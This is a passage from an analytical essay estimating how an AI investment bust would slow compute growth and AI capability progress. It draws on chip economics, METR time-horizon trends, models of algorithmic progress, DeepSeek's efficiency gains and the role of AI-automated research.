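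Buying a chip makes financial sense only at a much higher rent than running one already owned. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, or 97 cents an hour if it runs constantly for four years. Running costs of about 50 cents an hour bring the rent a buyer needs to nearly $1.50, before interest and the rest of the server. At any rent between 50 cents and $1.50, nobody would buy another H100 at that price, but owners would still run the ones they had.

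OpenAI's bills also suggest that electricity is a small part of the cost. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025 and ended the year with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Running that much capacity constantly for a year would use about $1.7 billion of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The comparison with unused fiber

The optical fiber left unused after the telecom bust could last for decades in the ground and used no electricity until someone connected it. Its owners could also increase an old cable's capacity by putting better equipment at each end. The surplus was therefore still useful years later, when internet traffic had grown enough to need it.

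Surplus chips would lose their value much faster than surplus fiber. The computing performance that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, and energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. Chips stored for five years would have to compete with new ones that did about four times as much work per dollar and more than three times as much per watt. The surplus would therefore be useful mainly to people who could afford to run the chips soon after the bust.

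AI chips were also in much heavier use before any bust than fiber had been. Phone companies had laid fiber for traffic that had yet to arrive, while in 2026 customers were renting even four-year-old chips at rising prices. Demand for AI would have to fall enough to end the chip shortage before many chips sat idle.

Buildings and power connections are more like fiber. About 35% of Alphabet's third-quarter technical investment went into data centers, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. A data center left half empty during a bust could later be filled with a new generation of chips, which is one reason compute might jump when large training runs resume.

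### Why less compute might be available

The calculations above assume that every purchased chip will have somewhere to run, but even during the boom some did not. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company lacked finished buildings with power. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* collects this remark and similar ones from other executives. If data center developers ran out of money before finishing construction, many of the 11 million to 20 million H100-equivalents awaiting installation could stay in storage. In the worst case, chip sales and construction would both stop suddenly, leaving only the 33 million to 42 million H100-equivalents already running.

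Chip owners could sell stranded chips to someone with room for them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Apart from Oracle, these companies are unlikely to lack the money to power a nearly finished building. Chips are more likely to be stranded at neoclouds and other smaller owners, whose bankruptcy could leave them idle for months while creditors argued over them.

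Even flat spending would put more strain on the electricity supply. Chips have become cheaper and more efficient at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on them has added roughly the same demand for power from year to year. Repeating the 2026 budget in 2027 would therefore require about as many new gigawatts as in 2026. If utilities couldn't supply them, the extra chips would sit unused or replace older ones that were still worth running, and the stock would grow by less than 81%.

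Memory is another limit that money can't quickly remove. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson doubts that many planned data centers will open on time, citing shortages of power, memory and construction workers. The price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take 69% of 2027 production of DRAM, the main kind of working memory.

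But a bust would also ease these shortages. When memory makers and utilities can't keep up with demand, some of the extra spending only raises prices. A moderate cut might then lower prices before it reduced the number of chips sold, so halving spending could reduce new compute by less than half. The shortages would limit compute more if memory makers responded to the bust by canceling new factories, because supply would then still be short when spending recovered.

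Owners would probably switch off their oldest chips first, since those earn the least for the electricity they use. If rental prices fell so far that owners shut down every chip sold before 2025, the world would lose about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the stock at the end of 2026. Even if spending halved in 2027, the chips bought that year would more than replace the lost capacity.

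## How much slower AI would improve with less compute

Even after a deep cut in spending, frontier developers' compute would probably keep growing each year, but more slowly than it has been. To estimate how that would affect AI progress, researchers need a measure of capability to compare with compute. They usually use the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% success rate on tasks of that length.

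METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and that the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The professionals start each task with no background on it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

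In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) updated the estimate in January with a revised set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it again in November.

| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
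| January 2026 | Whole period | 6.5 months | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

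### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of how compute affects this trend. It starts from two assumptions. The first is that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

horizon = F(algorithms × training compute)

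F can be any smooth function. The second assumption is that developers improve their algorithms by running experiments:

yearly improvement in algorithms = constant × algorithms^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here λ is how much extra experimental compute helps, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Both are positive. Dividing by the level of algorithms gives their growth rate:

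growth of algorithms = constant × (experimental compute)^λ ÷ algorithms^β

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the rate of algorithmic improvement settles at λ/β times that rate, where the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow equally fast. If algorithms improve faster than this, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows down, and if they improve more slowly, progress speeds up.

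The growth of the horizon is then the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithms, multiplied by a number γ. This number is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that could only happen if γ was constant too. Horizon growth is then a fixed multiple of compute growth, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

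These growth rates compound, so if compute is quadrupling every year, halving its growth rate means it doubles every year instead. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, quadrupling compute every year implies that horizons double about every 6.8 months, close to METR's original trend. If compute only doubles every year, horizons double about every 13.6 months.

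The model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, halving the growth of compute reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the developer keeps hiring at its usual pace. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing, hiring would eventually sustain only about a tenth of the previous horizon growth. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough research to keep progress going without more chips.

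### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of very different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark (R² = 0.906).

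The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949. A slope (γ) of 0.454 means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

This is decent evidence for the link between training compute and horizons, though it comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

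The test also provides little evidence for the assumption that matters most in a bust, that better algorithms require more experimental compute. Comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show how developers found those algorithms. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A forecast with no bust in it

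Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. The model predicts that AI will first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

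The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown starts. AI becomes able to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability only about two years late. The delay grows to seven years if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, because each further gain would then take more compute than the last.

OpenAI wasn't planning for a bust when it made this projection, so the model predicts the four-year delay even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI also expects compute growth to slow without a crash, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. A developer growing at OpenAI's recent pace would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these delays would push that to about 2035. A forecaster who compares a bust with the old trend, rather than with this expected slowdown, will therefore attribute too much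 of the delay to the bust.

These dates are already outdated. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of what METR found.

### From 27 hours to a month

METR's latest figure for AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete half the time, is 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. Reaching that would take 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at the current rate, which would be around September 2027. If the horizon's growth rate halved immediately, it would take 19 months, until about June 2028.

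A bust would not halve it immediately, because companies would still receive the chips they had already bought. The last column of the table assumes the slowdown starts a year after November 2026.

| Task length | No slowdown | Growth halves at once | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 working months (500 hours) | 15 months | 30 months | 18 months |
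| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 45 months | 33 months |

With a year's lag, the bust would not delay month-long tasks, but it would delay year-long ones by almost a year. If the true starting point is 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, every date in the first column moves by a little over four months.

Some critics doubt that METR's tasks reveal much about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

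If Naam is right, a bust would matter more because AI would still have much further to go when the money ran short. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's current rate and 36 months at half that rate, so the same slowdown would delay AI by another 18 months.

### Did more compute cause the recent speed-up?

Time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025, which provides a test of the model on data that Whitfill and colleagues didn't have. By their rule, compute must also have been doubling about twice as fast. Compute used to grow three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, so it would have had to grow 8- to 15-fold a year to explain the current pace.

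Compute doesn't seem to have grown that fast. Epoch AI's figures show OpenAI's annual compute spending rising from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Because compute also got cheaper, OpenAI's compute grew roughly 2.8-fold, no faster than before. By then, AI time horizons were already doubling every three to four months. The tripling of OpenAI's compute budget in 2026 implies about a fourfold increase in compute.

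Anthropic's R&D compute bill rose from an estimated $4.1 billion in all of 2025 to as much as $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, which suggests that its R&D compute was growing about sixfold a year. Under the rule, that growth would shorten the doubling time from seven months to between 4.3 and 5.4 months. So faster compute growth could explain part of the speed-up at Anthropic, but probably not all of it, and it explains little of what happened in 2024 and 2025.

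Some of the rest came from new training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. On those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks, and to let models use more compute on each answer.

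Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The older link with compute may therefore still hold for work that developers haven't specifically trained models to do, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure.

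*METR Time Horizons* concludes that AI progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because developers found that reinforcement learning made models much better while using a small part of their training compute. It predicted that the gains would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and developers could no longer easily expand it tenfold. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

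AI systems that help with research are another possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this cause at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But training compute is only part of R&D compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that researchers who get more done with AI also need more compute to test their ideas, and that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this need is counted.

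The effect of a bust depends on whether these other causes also need more compute. Suppose compute growth still produces one doubling every seven months, as it used to, and the rest of today's progress doesn't depend on it. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to only about 4.8. Month-long tasks would arrive in about 13 months, instead of the 19 expected if all progress slowed with compute. This probably underestimates the slowdown in a long bust, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and AI systems that do research all run on the same chips. Their use of compute could grow faster than the total only because it started small.

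### If compute stopped growing

The equations behind the proportional rule imply that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, although the rule itself implies that it would stop completely. With experimental compute fixed, developers would still run as many experiments as before and find improvements, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

The rule is wrong in this case because it describes the rate at which algorithmic progress eventually settles after compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when compute is growing fast, half of the adjustment happens within months. The slower compute grows, the longer the adjustment takes, and if compute is flat, progress keeps slowing but never stops.

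They estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so an example needs one more assumption. In this example, β is 1, λ is 0.95, and compute quadruples every year until it suddenly stops growing. Horizons, which had been growing 3.4-fold a year, would grow by 46% in the first year after that, 23% in the second and 15% in the third. Doubling would take almost three years, compared with about seven months before.

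The same equations give the effect of a one-year bust after which compute returns to quadrupling every year. The world's stock of chips would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 if buyers repeated their 2026 spending and 1.4-fold if they halved it. These two cases assume that frontier developers' R&D compute grows at the same rate as the stock.

| Compute growth during the bust year | Horizon growth that year | Months behind at the end of the year | Eventual delay |
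|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (no slowdown) | 3.4-fold | 0 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 2.2-fold | 4 | 6 months |
| 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 5 | 7 months |
| 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 6 | 9 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 8 | 12 months |

The delay continues to grow after the money returns, because algorithms improve more slowly for a while when developers have missed a year of larger experiments. It eventually reaches the figure that the proportional rule gives:

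eventual delay = length of the bust × (1 − share of compute growth that continues)

If compute growth halves for two years, AI advances expected long afterward arrive a year late. This assumes that developers don't catch up after the bust by expanding compute faster than they did before it.

A developer could also hide the slowdown for a while by using more of its compute for training. OpenAI used about a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024. Raising that share to 40% would make training runs four times as large without any new chips, which at Whitfill and colleagues' γ would almost double the time horizon. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep enlarging their training runs this way for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed. But raising the share to 40% would leave a third less compute for experiments, so the developer's algorithms would improve more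 slowly. New models might therefore still look impressive a year or more into a bust, even as research for later models slowed.

### How long a bust would delay advanced AI

Few people have published an estimate of the delay in years. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. His guess doesn't isolate the effect of less compute, because it covers both the lost investment and what a crash might reveal about how slowly businesses were adopting AI.

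By the formula above, a two-year delay from lost compute alone would take four years of compute growing at half its usual rate, or two years of no growth. The slump in technology spending after 2000 lasted about that long for firms such as Nortel, but a short credit squeeze would end much sooner. Todd's guess is therefore easier to justify if the crash also shows that the technology is weaker than investors believed.

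Todd also thought share prices could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers earn steady income from other businesses. He later said this seemed less plausible than when he first wrote, because companies had since borrowed so much for AI and their capital expenditure had grown so large relative to revenue. However, a cut in investment might take a couple of years to take effect, and by then better models might have attracted new investors.

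A two-year delay also represents more AI progress than it did in 2024. Horizons grow about 11-fold in two years if they double every seven months, but about 100-fold if they double every 3.6 months.

In the autumn of 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz expected a crash to have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. That could be right if the bust is short, if developers can get by with less new compute, or if superintelligence is so close that they have already ordered most of the chips they need. His more recent writing fits the last possibility. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. If so, a bust in 2027 would come too late to matter much, unless it made developers switch off chips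 they already had.

A lasting cut in compute would make the *International AI Safety Report*'s slow scenario for 2030 more likely. In its fastest scenario, however, AI systems speed up AI research, which could make up for some of the missing chips. The model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes this won't happen, so the delays it predicts are probably too long if AI can do much of the research, though they are probably too short if the returns to compute are already falling.

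## Whether efficiency gains would make up for scarce compute

Developers with fewer chips could still build better models by finding methods that need less compute. The delay estimates above assume that developers find these methods by running experiments, which a compute shortage would slow. Some people argue instead that a shortage makes researchers look harder for ways to use less compute. That view became popular in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching its American rivals' models with far fewer chips.

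### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach the same test score. If the old method takes 10²¹ operations and the new one takes 10²⁰, the new method is ten times as efficient at that score.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that comparing systems this way leaves out everything the older ones couldn't do at all, which is probably the larger part of progress.

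Language models' efficiency improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in roughly a decade, or about 2.8-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summed the effects of individual inventions up to 2023 and got 2.1-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold is higher but very uncertain.

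None of these estimates covers 2026, when progress seems to have sped up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

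A rough estimate of the current rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a one-point rise in the index always takes the same multiple of effective compute. It also assumes that effective compute used to grow 14-fold a year, 4-fold from more compute and 3.5-fold from better algorithms. Progress at 1.4 to 1.9 times the old pace would then require effective compute to grow 40- to 150-fold a year. If training compute still grew 4-fold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 10- to 38-fold. This estimate counts gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, but reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, so developers could not sustain such a rate on a fixed stock of chips.

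### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year later, new rules blocked the H800 too.

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report puts the training at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released five months before V3. V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

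Ordinary progress explains little of that elevenfold difference, because at threefold a year, five months of progress accounts for a factor of only 1.6. Much of the rest came from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Meta had chosen a simpler design because it was easier to train reliably. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote its own software to work around the H800's slow connections. Meta had less reason to do this because it had so many chips.

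Scarcity therefore changed which methods DeepSeek used, but most of those methods came from elsewhere. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 17 innovations in V3 and found that DeepSeek developed five of them. That share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models, came from Google. Training a model to predict several tokens at once came from Meta, and training it to fill gaps in the middle of a text came from OpenAI. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed that the approach worked.

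DeepSeek may also have learned directly from its rivals' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

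Moonshot made one efficiency gain that owed little to richer rivals. It came from Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan, a researcher outside the large companies, had developed Muon on very small models. Moonshot got it to work on large ones and reported in 2025 that it roughly halved the compute needed to train them.

Such savings have not closed the gap with American developers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design AI experiments, and left three recent Chinese models out of its trend for frontier models because none was at the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

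A bust would repeat the Chinese experience only if some developers still had plenty of compute. If OpenAI had to cut back while Google kept spending, OpenAI could copy Google's published methods and hire people who knew the unpublished ones. But if every developer cut back at once, there would be fewer new methods to copy.

### How much compute past inventions needed

Barnett mainly asked how many known methods researchers could have found under strict limits on compute. The study covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the first phase of training, that developers used in Llama 3 and V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute its inventors used for the paper that introduced it.

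About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on a machine with eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations. At the price and utilization assumed earlier for training runs, they would take 44 hours on a single H100 and cost about $100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they produce the same results as older methods more efficiently, although some tests still required many chips at once. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

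But the catalog leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that companies kept secret. These omissions are probably very large. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final training runs, while the published experiments behind FlashAttention, a widely used way of making Transformers run faster, would cost about $1,600 today. Some of OpenAI's money went to synthetic data and unreleased models, but the company would have had little reason to spend so much on experiments if discovery were as cheap as the published record suggests.

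The compute needed per invention has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that needed significant compute. If this continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would cost about $2.5 million at the same prices. Any frontier developer could afford that in a bust. But if only one idea in fifty worked and each took that much compute to test, each success would cost $125 million, and a developer that lost half its experimental budget would find about half as many successful ideas.

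It would probably lose less than half, because researchers work differently when they are short of compute. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for inventions that suit smaller systems. Most of the 36 innovations come from years when leading developers had plenty of compute, so we can't use them to estimate how much such changes would save.

### Inventions that pay off only at large scale

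Small experiments save compute only if their results hold for large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern features from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most individual features made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, added up to a 7.9-fold gain. This was less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because some of the improvements overlap. Even after they added estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total was under 100-fold, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

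Researchers found much of the missing progress by comparing Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating from such results, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient for the training runs of 2017 and 352 times as efficient for those of 2023. Most of that increase came from training larger models and required no new invention.

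Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, also mattered more at larger scale. Together, it and the switch to Transformers account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

If training runs stopped growing in a bust, developers would keep the efficiency they already had but lose this source of further gains. They would also have trouble recognizing an invention as important as the Transformer, because it can look ordinary in small tests. Some methods might even improve large models while making small ones worse, and a developer that could afford only small tests would reject them.

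However, this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 23,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's V3. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect of scale in published models and found it negligible. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what an extreme dependence on scale would mean:

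capability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

In a hypothetical case where algorithmic efficiency and training compute both stand at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling efficiency alone leaves capability unchanged, but doubling both raises it to 40,000. If AI development worked this way, researchers could keep making discoveries throughout a bust, but models would not improve until large training runs resumed.

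The same paper also gives a less pessimistic explanation for Gundlach's result. Developers may have expected to keep scaling and so found methods that work best at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit the scale they had. DeepSeek's efforts to get more out of the H800 fit this explanation, though V3 was still a large model by the standards of its time.

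### Whether researchers can replace chips

A developer that loses experimental compute could also try to choose its experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute and researchers contribute equally to a developer's progress, and the developer loses half its compute. With an elasticity of 2.6, it would need 62% more researchers to keep up its pace. With an elasticity of 1, it would need twice as many. At 0.5 or lower, no number of researchers would be enough.

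Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two contradictory answers. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and employees can replace each other.

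They then counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run. Because frontier models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

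Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. In later figures for OpenAI, final training runs made up less than a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio.

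Even if the second answer is right, a bust might harm research less than that answer seems to imply. The number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute used in a frontier training run. A developer that halved both could run as many of these experiments as before. Its algorithms could keep improving at about the usual pace, and most of the lost progress would come from training smaller models.

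### When AI does the research

AI systems could greatly increase a company's research labor even if it hired nobody. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

However, Anthropic, the company METR observed, was not short of compute. Its R&D compute seems to have been growing about sixfold a year, so the lack of a bottleneck may depend on a supply of new chips that a bust would interrupt. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

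Tadepalli makes this dependence explicit with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI itself. The split assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying steeply more for each additional chip. If it couldn't, it probably added less compute, and AI accounts for more of the gain.

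Under the same formula, if a bust halved R&D compute and labor stayed the same, software would improve roughly 27% more slowly. AI would have to make research labor about 76% more productive to make up for it.

AI systems can already save experimental compute on small problems. In the TasteVal benchmark, an AI model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

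Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match a result that took them 40 chip-hours in about 17. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A 2.3-fold advantage across all of a company's research would more than make up for losing half its experimental compute.

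TasteVal can't show whether the advantage extends that far. Its tasks give quick, clear feedback, and nobody can discover on one H100 which methods will work well on 100,000. Recent models reach a good result much sooner than earlier ones, but their final scores are improving no faster than before. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. In a bust, reaching good results sooner would help developers more with routine improvements than with finding another invention like the Transformer.

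### Automated researchers also need chips

Unlike human researchers, automated ones run on the same chips as the experiments. TasteVal doesn't count the compute that the models use to read, plan and write. If Opus 5.5 does 40 chip-hours of experiments in 17 chip-hours, it saves about 23, worth $62 at October's rent for an H100. A large model that works on a problem for days could plausibly use more than 23 chip-hours on its own reading, planning and writing. If the same experiments ran on 1,000 chips, the saving would be about $62,000, and the model would need little more compute to plan them. Automated researchers therefore relieve a compute shortage most clearly when they improve large experiments.

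Replacing people with AI could also make research more sensitive to a cut in compute. In Greenblatt's formula, halving R&D compute slows progress by only 27% if people do the work, because the number of researchers doesn't change. If AI does all the work on the same chips, the cut halves both labor and experiments, and progress slows by 50%. A company that automated its research might still be ahead of one that relied on people, even after the larger slowdown.

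Better algorithms would offset some of the compute shortage by letting each chip do more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways this could happen. AI systems could need less compute to run, so that the same chips supply more research labor, or they could take over tasks that only people can do now. By design, the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, AI could do this if labor can replace compute and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If labor can't replace compute, each discovery would have to make the next one easier, which they think is unlikely.

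A developer would weigh automated research against other uses of its chips. If a bust began with falling AI revenue, the developer could run automated researchers on the chips its customers no longer used, at little cost beyond electricity.

If credit tightened while customers kept buying, running automated researchers would use chips that could otherwise serve customers. A developer that needed cash would have to decide whether its next model was worth the lost sales.

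Developers can lay off staff more easily than they can get out of their chip contracts, so they would also have a reason to give more of the research to AI systems, even if those systems were somewhat worse at it than the people they replaced.

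## Whether the field would shrink to a few firms

Hundreds of companies rent out AI chips, but only a handful train frontier models. In a bust, most of the rental companies could close or merge while every frontier developer survived. Losing one or two frontier developers would change the risks from AI much more, because it would change how hard the others race.

### How weaker companies lose their independence

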